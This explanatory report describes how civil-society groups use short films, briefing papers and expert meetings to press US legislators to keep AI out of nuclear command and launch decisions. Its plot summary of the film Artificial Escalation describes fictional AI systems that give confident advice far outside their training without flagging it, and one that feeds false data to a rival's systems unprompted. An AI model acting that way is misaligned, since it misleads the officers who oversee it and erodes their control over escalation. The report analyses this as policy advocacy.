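# How civil-society campaigns use films, scenarios and briefings to influence legislators on AI in nuclear command

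## Nuclear command, AI and the route to Congress

Several advocacy groups campaign to keep artificial intelligence (AI) out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They mostly try to persuade legislators, especially members of the US Congress, through fictional films, briefing papers, expert meetings and endorsements from well-known people. Most of this activity has taken place since 2021. It borrows a good deal from an older campaign against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

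Scenario media are fictional films, written scenarios and simulations that show a possible future to influence a present decision. One example is *Artificial Escalation*, a 2023 short film about AI in nuclear command.

Five organisations come up repeatedly. The Future of Life Institute, which made that film, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists is a think tank founded in November 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project. The Arms Control Association is a Washington membership organisation that publishes the magazine *Arms Control Today* and briefs officials and reporters. Council for a Livable World lobbies Congress on nuclear weapons, endorses candidates and raises money for them. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty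 on autonomous weapons.

These groups are not fully independent of one another. For example, the Future of Life Institute funded a one-day workshop for 30 people from government, think tanks, universities and philanthropy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on their discussion.

### The chain of nuclear command

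Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state relies on to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. In the United States it consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Many are decades old, and the Pentagon is replacing a large share of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an official estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising NC3 between 2025 and 2034. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the basic requirement as "always/never", meaning that crews must always be able to launch when the president orders it and that no weapon may ever launch by accident or without the president's authority.

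The chain begins when infrared satellites detect a missile launch, within minutes of liftoff. Ground-based radars then track the missile. An older kind of AI is already used at this stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States uses rule-based software to merge early-warning data from several command centres. Newer machine learning could help to separate real missiles from false tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the example of software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude.

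Next, operators must assess whether an attack is really under way. They look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, so that one faulty sensor is less likely to cause a false alarm. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than human analysts can, and flag readings that suggest a broken sensor. This would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But Agahi points out that detecting a launch is a different problem from judging whether it is a threat. That judgement depends on the political and military context, which software may not have.

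If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency call with the defence secretary and the country's most senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These advisers describe the possible attack and explain the options, which come largely from war plans that staff have already prepared. At this stage, AI could draft or rank options, or predict how an adversary will react. Participants in the Federation's workshop placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. The stakes are high, there is little real-world data for a model to learn from, and people may have no time to check the output. Participants worried much less about logistics and maintenance.

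The decision belongs to the president alone. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a separate paper on launch authority. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detection, communication and the launch procedure would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. This is the worst case, in which the president wants to respond before the warheads land. The president could also wait, because American submarines might well survive a first strike. A machine could take over this decision if, for example, a government built a system that retaliated automatically whenever its sensors reported an attack.

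To give the order, the president uses the "football", a satchel that a military aide always keeps nearby, and proves his identity with codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The order goes to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations. STRATCOM passes it to the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines, who carry out the launch. AI might help verify that a message is genuine or keep communications working under attack. In principle, software could also carry out the launch in place of the crews.

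### Two distinctions

Campaigners and their critics often disagree about where in this chain a rule should apply. Two pairs of terms help distinguish their positions.

The launch decision is the decision to use a nuclear weapon, as distinct from the warning, analysis and planning that come before it. Decision support is software that gathers, interprets or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. A law that only barred AI from making the launch decision would still allow AI at every earlier step. General Anthony Cotton made roughly this distinction while commander of STRATCOM, when he said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop.

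"Human in the loop" means that no one can use a weapon unless a person takes a positive action to authorise it. Meaningful human control is stricter, because the person must also have the time, information and ability to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a review of other people's proposals, describes a still stricter version of meaningful human control, in which humans must be central to choosing the targets and the time, place and manner of use, not just oversee the machine.

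A hypothetical case shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose warning software reports a 95 per cent probability of a large attack, and the president has eight minutes left. The software has merged thousands of sensor readings in a way that nobody on the call can reconstruct. Its engineers trained it mostly on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from. The president personally gives the order to launch, using the correct codes. A human is in the loop but has no way to tell whether the warning is correct.

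Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this problem worse. Participants in the Federation's workshop heard that there is considerable research on people who follow machine instructions even when they can see obvious reasons not to. Some participants were more hopeful and thought that AI might offset certain human biases, or might give leaders more time by speeding up the analysis. Others replied that faster analysis could just as easily push leaders to decide sooner.

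Governments have not settled which standard they mean. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. On a plain reading, that includes some decision support as well as the launch decision. Four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions, but the Federation of American Scientists found little understanding of what meaningful human control would involve in practice. A law against machines launching nuclear weapons is therefore much easier to draft than a law that guarantees a person enough time and information to refuse.

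### How a proposal becomes defence law

The most visible way for a member of Congress to take up a campaigner's idea is to introduce a stand-alone bill, one that covers only that subject. A committee then has to consider it, party leaders have to find time for a vote, and the House and Senate have to pass identical text. The Senate often needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate. Finally the president has to sign the bill, or Congress has to override a veto.

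Few bills get that far. *US Congress Legislature*, a page from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023–2024 and 275 completed, or about 1.4 per cent. That Congress produced the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), but the previous one completed only about 2 per cent of its measures. Most unsuccessful measures fail without a vote because committees have limited time and never take them up.

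Defence proposals can also become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy and authorises military spending, although separate laws provide the money. Congress enacted a defence authorisation for 64 fiscal years in a row through 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process, and it enacted another for 2026. Concerned Veterans for America, in *What is the NDAA and why should you care about it?*, notes that members see the NDAA as "must-pass" legislation and so try to attach their own projects to it. A proposal on AI and nuclear weapons that could never get floor time by itself can be included in a bill that leaders already intend to pass.

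The NDAA normally moves through Congress as follows:

1. **Committee drafts.** After the president's budget request and a round of hearings, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write their own version. Subcommittees go first, and then the full committee debates and amends the text. The Senate committee does most of this in closed session.
2. **Floor votes.** Each chamber considers amendments and passes its version. The House has sometimes allowed hundreds of amendments, many of which it adopts in batches. The Senate usually proceeds by unanimous agreement on which amendments to consider, and needs 60 votes where it cannot get one.
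3. **Compromise text.** Negotiators, mainly from the two armed services committees, settle the differences. Where they do this through a formal conference committee, neither chamber can amend the result. Members must take or leave the whole package.
4. **Signature.** The president receives the bill as a single document and cannot strike out individual provisions.

A provision that gets into a committee draft has a considerable advantage, because opponents then have to organise to remove it. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on autonomous weapons and military AI on 8 June 2026. Only two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee, on which Reed is the senior Democrat, finished a draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 that largely followed the bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft included a ban on using AI for the decision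 to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon.

Negotiators can still drop a provision from the final text. MeriTalk reported that in December 2025 they left out a proposal to override state AI laws, even though President Trump and senior Republicans in Congress wanted it. The compromise text came out on a Sunday night, and according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025), the House was likely to vote as early as the following week. An advocacy group that learns at this stage that its provision is gone can do very little about it that year.

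This makes success hard to count. Representative Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania, discussing his own record with TribLive, said that a bill may be "attached to something bigger and not show up in the stats". Similar wording in an NDAA is also hard to trace, because it may come from a failed bill, a campaigner's draft, or committee staff who had the same idea.

### Directive 3000.09

Some rules on military AI come from the Pentagon rather than Congress, including Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. A deputy secretary of defense issued the directive in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary approved a replacement in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials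 must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions that include certain defensive systems that a person supervises. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate", or who decides.

The directive applies only to weapon systems. A program that interprets radar data or ranks options for the president is not a weapon, so most nuclear decision support appears to fall outside it.

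The directive is also much easier to change than a law, since an administration can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's review process into law, so a future administration would need another act of Congress to remove it.

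## How campaigners use fictional films

The Future of Life Institute's fictional films about military AI include *Slaughterbots* (2017) and its sequel *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* (2021), which are about autonomous weapons, and *Artificial Escalation* (2023), which is about nuclear command. The campaigners behind the films believed that officials would not act on a danger they could not picture, and that talks and open letters had not helped officials picture it correctly.

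### Why campaigners turned to film

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried other methods before film. In 2015 he spoke in Geneva to member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. He told the diplomats that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction, so a ban was in their own countries' interest. The American and British delegates did not like the argument. Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that supporters of a treaty then realised they would need "more than PowerPoint presentations". In July 2015 they published an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers signed, but Russell came to think that they also had to explain the problem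 visually.

Russell wanted a video partly because many people had the wrong idea of autonomous weapons. He told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for a magazine on nuclear and other man-made risks, that a very senior Defense Department official had assured him in a meeting that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never worried about that. He was concerned that one person could launch an unlimited number of small weapons, and he thought a video would make this clear.

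Nuclear command is even harder to picture, because no country has fought a nuclear war with AI in its command system. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that the film *Artificial Escalation* was meant to show how AI could "fuel escalation faster than humans can independently assess, signal intentions, and de-escalate". He added that world leaders were then considering how AI might threaten international peace and security.

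The institute also believes that this method has worked before. In 2023 it gave an award to the makers of two films from 1983. In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. *The Day After* is a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) credits the films with influencing policymakers and leading to "tangible, preventative action from leaders", but offers no evidence for this. Even if the claim is right, a short online video may not have the same effect as these full-length films, which had mass audiences.

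### The plot of *Artificial Escalation*

The production company Space Film & VFX made *Artificial Escalation* for the Future of Life Institute, which released it on 17 July 2023. The film is based on the institute's *Artificial Escalation* backstory, a more detailed written timeline that the account below follows.

The story starts in March 2027, when Stratoenergetics, a fictional contractor, wins approval to add decision-support software called TLDR to the US military's new command system. TLDR analyses data from across the armed forces and recommends actions. Its developers train it on simulations and compare its advice with that of a team of human experts until the two closely agree. The software is fully in use by 2030 and gives sound advice in several tense incidents near Taiwan. China builds a similar system. Both countries want better intelligence and more time for their commanders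 to decide, according to *Artificial Escalation*, the film's companion article, which three of the institute's leaders wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Meanwhile, relations between the two countries get worse. The United States gives Taiwan cruise missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and does not allow inspections to confirm which they carry. China abandons its policy of never using nuclear weapons first and starts keeping its missiles ready to launch at very short notice.

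At 2:18 a.m. US Mountain Time on 26 October 2032, a Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR correctly identifies it as an unpiloted aircraft that could carry weapons, and offers several options. Taiwanese commanders choose to shoot it down. Chinese commanders want to respond, and have been looking for an excuse to try an experimental AI cyberweapon. They launch it at Taiwan's military network at 2:26. They don't know that this network is linked to the US command system, which is linked to US nuclear command. The cyberweapon gets into the nuclear system by sending a specially written fax to a machine in Nebraska.

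US software detects the intrusion a minute later. TLDR urgently requests a higher alert level, and an operator at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attacks, agrees. Between 2:28:13 and 2:28:37, automated systems on the two sides react to each other. A Chinese system that monitors US nuclear command raises its alert level. An American system detects this, and TLDR readies US missile defences, which it can do without human approval. Chinese software treats this as a possible sign of a nuclear first strike. It starts to protect and relocate China's missiles and to feed false data to American systems, "without anyone deliberately choosing to do so".

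TLDR is now receiving data unlike anything in its training. It recommends moving to DEFCON 2, the second-highest US alert level, and officers accept with little argument. The Chinese system recommends sending small underwater drones closer to the American missile submarines they are following, and officers accept that too. One drone gets too close to the USS *Nebraska*, which launches a decoy torpedo. The drone is not allowed to attack a nuclear-armed submarine without a coded order, but it is also programmed to self-destruct to avoid capture. It explodes next to the hull, and the submarine sinks with everyone aboard, about 25 minutes after the first drone went off course.

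Events then slow down. After a furious debate among his advisers, the US president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. Taiwan believes an invasion is starting and fires 34 conventional cruise missiles at bases on the mainland. China cannot tell whether these missiles are nuclear, and its leaders conclude from them and the American cyberattack that a first strike is under way. China launches its remaining 376 land-based warheads at 3:51, and the United States fires back within minutes.

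In total, 1,023 warheads reach their targets. Several hundred million people die in the first week, and smoke from the fires then blocks out the sun and ruins harvests for years. In the timeline, nearly 8 billion people are left to starve. The institute's own web page for the film gives a much lower estimate, that a nuclear winter could kill two in three people on Earth.

### What the plot illustrates

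The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation* web page gives three reasons to keep AI out of critical parts of nuclear command, and connects each to the film.

The first is the nature of AI, which the institute describes as unpredictable, unreliable and vulnerable to cyberattack. Because AI would train mostly on simulations, it might respond erratically to anything unexpected. For example, TLDR is already far outside its training when it recommends going to DEFCON 2, but it gives firm advice and does not warn anyone of this. The Chinese system misreads the missile defences for a different reason. Human experts had taught it that the United States would ready those defences early in a first strike, although American plans were to do so late, and the software applied this mistaken assumption correctly and very quickly.

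The second reason is speed. AI could leave commanders less time to understand events and talk to one another, and people who must decide quickly are more likely to trust a computer. The 24 seconds of automated reactions are the clearest example. In their *Bulletin* article, Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Tegmark compare such interactions to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out trillions of dollars in under an hour.

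Speed explains the beginning of the story better than the end. More than an hour passes between the loss of the submarine and the first nuclear launch. The Taiwanese cruise missiles take 30 to 90 minutes to arrive, which is "plenty of time", according to the timeline, to tell China that they are not nuclear. Nobody does, because the two sides have no reliable way to communicate, and China would probably not have believed the message anyway.

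The third reason is that rival countries may adopt new technology before testing it properly. TLDR is a fairly weak example, since it takes about three years to introduce and then performs well in several real incidents. The cyberweapon is a better example, because Chinese commanders use it for the first time in a live confrontation, without having firmly blocked it from entering nuclear systems.

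The Future of Life Institute's launch newsletter, *Hollywood Talks AI*, adds that the film shows people handing over too much control and losing the ability to tell what is real. According to the *Bulletin* article, most stories about losing control of AI involve either a machine that turns on people or a person who misuses one. Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark consider a third possibility more realistic, in which people willingly hand over control "under the illusion that they still have it". The officers in the film can reject any major recommendation but rarely do.

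In the timeline, no AI system decides to launch a nuclear weapon. The software detects, interprets, recommends and changes alert levels, and most of the damage is done by the time either country's leaders consider a nuclear strike. A law that only barred AI from making the launch decision would have changed almost nothing in the story. The film's plot therefore supports the stricter standard of meaningful human control, as well as limits on decision support. The institute similarly wants countries to prohibit some uses of AI in nuclear command, reduce the risks of others and make sure that humans always keep control.

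The disaster also depends on several choices that have little to do with AI. The United States supplies missiles that China cannot distinguish from nuclear ones, China adopts a policy of launching on warning, and neither country sets up a dependable hotline. A viewer could reasonably conclude that inspections or better communications would do more good than a rule on software.

### *Slaughterbots* and its sequel

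*Slaughterbots* came out on 13 November 2017 and runs for 7 minutes and 47 seconds. Russell wrote a one-page outline, the production company Space Digital turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute then paid for the production. Russell told Crowder that little of his outline survived. The idea for the opening scene came entirely from Space Digital.

In that scene, the chief executive of StratoEnergetics, the same fictional firm that later sells TLDR, presents a new tiny drone with face recognition and an explosive charge to a live audience. The drone kills a mannequin on stage, and the executive explains how swarms of them could carry out selective mass attacks. The film then shows a series of killings by unknown attackers, whose targets include members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says that the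 film shows the result of combining existing technologies, and that "the window to act is closing fast".

The sales pitch illustrates his main claim, that a weapon that needs no human operator can kill on almost any scale. He told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". The later scenes illustrate his claims that attackers could choose victims by who they are and that nobody might ever find out who was responsible.

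The sequel, produced by Space Film & VFX, came out on 30 November 2021 and cuts between fictional news reports rather than following a single story. In *'If Human, Kill'*, Hambling (2021) matches the film's scenes to recent events. A gun in a parked car shoots voters at a polling station, much like the weapon that reportedly killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in 2020. Four-legged robots with rifles rob a bank, and a company had recently displayed a robot dog carrying a sniper rifle, although it was not autonomous. The small explosive drones that attack a nightclub resemble models shown at an arms fair. Between these scenes, fictional developers and officers insist that the technology is purely military and will not fall into the wrong hands.

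This film's main claim is about proliferation. In Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021), Tegmark said the weapons it shows would mostly "be used by civilians on civilians" because they are so small and cheap. The film also presents a remedy, a new treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, which the institute took from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

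The vivid scenes may have had an unintended effect. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, welcomed the attention the sequel brought to the subject. But he told Hambling that both films made autonomous weapons look precise, when real ones were still crude and unreliable. Hambling points out that some viewers might even want weapons that can tell an armed man from a child.

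### Timing, requests and audiences

The institute released all three films around meetings of the United Nations.

| Film | Release | UN meeting | Request to viewers | Campaign's audience figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | 13 November 2017 | First formal CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Support a ban | Over 70 million views by November 2021 |
| *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* | 30 November 2021 | CCW Sixth Review Conference | Sign an Amnesty International petition for a treaty | Over 10 million people by 21 December 2021 |
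| *Artificial Escalation* | 17 July 2023 | Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July | Learn about the risks and proposed policies, and share the film | None in the launch newsletter or annual report |

In 2017, *Slaughterbots* was one of several appeals made at the same time. In the days before the talks, more than 200 Canadian and 100 Australian scientists wrote to their prime ministers in support of a ban, according to a Future of Life Institute news release. For the sequel, the institute also published an interview about the film's ideas and a panel discussion with speakers from the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, asked readers to use the Amnesty petition to demand that their country "choose humanity, not Slaughterbots". *Artificial Escalation* came with a policy primer and the timeline.

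*Artificial Escalation* came with the least specific request of the three films. On its web page, campaigners asked viewers to read more and share the film, but did not ask them to contact a member of Congress or support a particular bill. The CCW films, by contrast, each supported a treaty that governments could discuss at a meeting within weeks of the release.

The view counts for *Slaughterbots* need some caution. The figure of 70 million comes from the headline of a Future of Life Institute press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), which does not break it down by platform. Counts for YouTube alone are far lower. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), by the analyst Paul Scharre, called the film effective propaganda but a poor argument for a ban, and put the total at over 2 million after about six weeks. *Real Life Terminators*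 (Blaxell, 2022) put it at nearly 3.5 million in August 2022. Views on other platforms and of copies of the film could account for the difference, but some platforms count a view after only a few seconds, even when the video starts automatically.

Jones (2021) reported in the *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* that over 10 million people had watched the sequel on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. This figure is probably a count of views rather than separate people, since platforms do not normally publish the number of separate viewers and one person can watch on all three. It also does not show how many viewers worked for a government or a legislature.

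### How the films are built

The films are all set in a near future that looks like the present. *Artificial Escalation* takes place nine years after its release, which gives governments time to install the software while many current officials could still be in office. The background is mostly real. The Pentagon does have a programme to connect the sensors of all its services into one network, and the written timeline cites papers on this, on Chinese nuclear policy and on Taiwan's defences. Those references support the individual elements of the story but do not establish how likely it is that so many things would go wrong in that order.

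The filmmakers also use settings and formats that viewers already know, including a product launch, television news and a military command centre, which can make the films very convincing. Russell reports that many of his colleagues in AI research thought the sales presentation in *Slaughterbots* was real. At the CCW meeting, however, the Russian ambassador, whose government opposed a treaty, angrily asked him why they were "discussing science fiction" and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

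None of the plots depends on an evil machine, and human villains get little attention. The killers in *Slaughterbots* remain unknown, and the sequel moves too quickly between attacks to follow any of the attackers. In *Artificial Escalation*, nobody wants a nuclear war, and American, Chinese and Taiwanese officers all make decisions that seem reasonable given what they know. These stories suggest that the problem is the technology and the lack of rules for it, rather than a wicked general who could be removed. The approach also suits an audience of diplomats because it does not put all the blame on one country.

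*Slaughterbots* is short enough to show at the start of a meeting or share on social media. Its length leaves little room for complications such as countermeasures, false alarms that people catch in time, or cases where AI helps prevent a mistake. Campaigners put much of the detail in accompanying articles and briefing papers, which most viewers probably never open.

Experts also vouch for the fiction. Russell speaks directly to the audience at the end of *Slaughterbots*. For *Artificial Escalation*, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark published their article in the *Bulletin* on the day of release, and used it to call for "hard limits" before the Security Council met. Because the policy proposals come from the experts rather than the story, a legislator who sees only the film may be alarmed without knowing what the campaigners want.

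One effect did outlast the releases. Russell had wanted to make a film partly to replace the pictures of the Terminator that news outlets used to illustrate stories about autonomous weapons. He noticed that they gradually began to use stills from *Slaughterbots* instead, though this is only his impression.

### Screenings for legislators

The best-documented screening was for diplomats. Common Dreams reported that Russell and the institute showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva during the November 2017 talks, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The institute said it hoped to influence delegates more indirectly with the sequel. Jones wrote that its large audience and press coverage "places the film well to influence United Nations delegates" at the conference in December 2021.

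There appears to be no public record that any of the three films was screened for members of Congress or their staff. The institute's annual report for 2023 describes *Artificial Escalation* and lists the year's work with policymakers, but does not mention a screening. It reports that Tegmark spoke at a Senate forum on AI that October, three months after the film came out. According to the report, his recommendations there included cybersecurity standards, a federal AI agency and legal liability for developers, but it lists none on nuclear command.

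The institute has reached Capitol Hill on this subject by other means. It supported more than a year of work by the Federation of American Scientists on AI and global risks, including nuclear weapons. That work led to an afternoon event in May 2026. The federation's announcement, *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum*, describes the event as a continuation of expert discussions and does not mention a film.

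Policy organisations in Washington sometimes show fiction to their audiences. The Atlantic Council think tank's 2021 event *Source Code* featured a short film about an army captain in 2065 who has lost focus while fighting on a remote-controlled battlefield. The think tank used the film to raise questions about military AI rather than to campaign for a ban. An advocacy group could also show a film privately or email a link to a congressional aide, and neither would normally leave a public record.

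## How campaigners use briefings, reports and endorsements

Campaigners also write a good deal for a much smaller audience of officials, legislative staff and specialists. They send these readers briefing papers, invite them to expert meetings and publicly endorse bills. They time letters and articles to coincide with the annual defence bill. US tax law limits how much of this work a charity can aim directly at legislation.

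### Briefing papers

The Future of Life Institute published three papers on AI in nuclear command between July 2023 and February 2025. The first was the primer that accompanied *Artificial Escalation*. In it, the institute reviewed existing research and said the contents did not reflect its own policy positions. The primer lists a dozen policy options, most of which come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a national commission on AI that Congress had set up. They include a ban on automatic retaliation, promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and better crisis hotlines. Nearly all are steps for nuclear-armed governments to take, often together. The primer does not mention the bill on AI and nuclear launch that members of Congress had introduced three months earlier.

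A congressional aide can use a paper like this as a reading guide without appearing to side with a campaign. But it gives little help in deciding what to do first. It calls human control over the launch decision a necessary starting point but does not rank the other options.

The institute gave its own position that November. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, made six recommendations to the United States:

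- prohibit or tightly restrict AI in the highest-risk parts of nuclear command, and require meaningful human control at each step
- write meaningful human control into law for any use of potentially lethal force, including conventional weapons
- renounce nuclear first strikes and expand hotlines with adversaries
- promote international standards for military AI
- test AI systems much more strictly before the military buys them
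- pay for research on the risks of AI in nuclear command

They also wanted the government to audit and license advanced civilian AI. Some of these proposals, such as a legal standard for lethal force, would need Congress to pass a law, but a president could renounce first strikes without one. In a footnote, Chaudhry and Klein refer readers to *Artificial Escalation* for a dramatised account of how AI systems could escalate a conflict. This is one of the few places where the institute directly links the film to a request for legislation.

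The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in Mumbai, addressed the third paper, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), to the governments of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The *Framework* proposes a joint declaration that humans will keep responsibility for nuclear decisions, including the decision-support systems behind them. The five countries would also promise not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command, and would voluntarily audit their own AI systems. The *Framework* concedes that it "may be utopian" to demand transparency about secret algorithms, and that verification would be particularly difficult.

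This framework came out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of unofficial talks among experts from the five countries between January 2022 and December 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group ran four in-person roundtables and several online conferences, and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid for most of the initiative, with occasional help from the Swiss foreign ministry and the Normandy region of France.

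| Paper | Main audience | What the institute wants | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primer, July 2023 | States and civil society | No formal position; a dozen options from other organisations | Mixed, from treaties to technical research |
| Recommendations, November 2023 | US government | Limits on AI in nuclear command, and meaningful human control over all lethal force | US law and executive policy |
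| Framework, February 2025 | Five permanent members of the Security Council | A joint declaration on human responsibility for nuclear decisions | Political commitment and voluntary measures |

None of the three papers names a bill or includes draft legal text. An aide who agreed with Chaudhry and Klein would still have to write a legal definition of meaningful human control, which is probably the hardest part.

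The Future of Life Institute has also written directly for the Senate. Its *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) proposes ways to carry out the AI policy roadmap that a group of senators had published a month earlier, in May 2024. Nuclear command is a small part of what the institute asks of Congress. Autonomous weapons and military AI together take up about one page of the paper, which also covers liability, export controls, deepfakes and several other subjects.

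### Expert meetings

The largest joint effort was an 18-month project by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute on AI and global risks. It covered nuclear command, biosecurity, cybersecurity, military AI and the governance of advanced AI. The institute paid for the project's two nuclear meetings and for the reports the federation wrote afterwards.

The first meeting, on 27 February 2025, was the one-day workshop for 30 people. It was unclassified and included staff from the executive branch and Congress. Its four sessions covered what counts as AI, where it might be most dangerous in nuclear command, how people respond to machines, and China. In its report, the Federation of American Scientists recommended that the government set criteria for judging proposed uses of AI and keep AI out of launch authority altogether. It also wanted officials to check whether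 a simpler change, such as a new procedure, could achieve the same benefit with less risk. These recommendations were mostly for the agencies that run nuclear command. The federation thought the timing was good because much of the US system was still too old to run AI, so officials could set rules before contractors installed it.

The second meeting, a roundtable in Washington on 10 February 2026, was larger and had more to do with Congress. More than 60 people attended, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Two legislators contributed their views: Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had sponsored the 2023 bill on AI and nuclear launch, and Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who chairs the House Armed Services subcommittee responsible for cyber issues and innovation. Participants received two background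 papers beforehand. In one, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against drawing too many lessons from nuclear history. He argued that inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium, but that computing power is a much poorer measure of how dangerous an AI system is.

In its report, the federation offers five policy options. The first is to set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, and the federation suggests that Congress could use oversight, reporting requirements and "defense authorization language" to do so. It says that no participant necessarily endorsed any of the options. The discussion did not settle whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall, and the federation favours some uses, such as maintenance and finding software vulnerabilities.

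Participants said that policymakers often do not understand current AI models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in them. This helps explain why campaigners hold these meetings, since a meeting can bring the two groups together even if nobody acts on its recommendations.

The project ended on 20 May 2026 with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington, where the organisers presented a final report, *Converging Risks*. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced awards for the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt; Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode; and Chris Meserole, who runs an AI industry forum. It also honoured two senators, Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It praised the senators' work on issues such as state AI laws, copyright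 and child safety, but did not mention nuclear command. Still, Blumenthal sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and an award is a friendly way to build a relationship with a legislator.

The announcement also lists Bacon and four other members of Congress as invited guests. One was Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat whose AI Guardrails Act would ban the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The federation wrote the announcement before the event, so it does not show which of them attended.

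The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the work behind its own papers and those of the federation and the Strategic Foresight Group, though a legislator who received papers from all three might reasonably count them as separate sources of advice. The federation discloses the funding in its reports and says the views are its authors' own. Its reports are noticeably more cautious than the institute's recommendations of November 2023, which suggests that the institute did not simply dictate the conclusions.

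### Endorsements

An endorsement is a public statement of support for a bill. Making one takes almost no money or effort, and members of Congress can learn from it who will be pleased if they support the bill.

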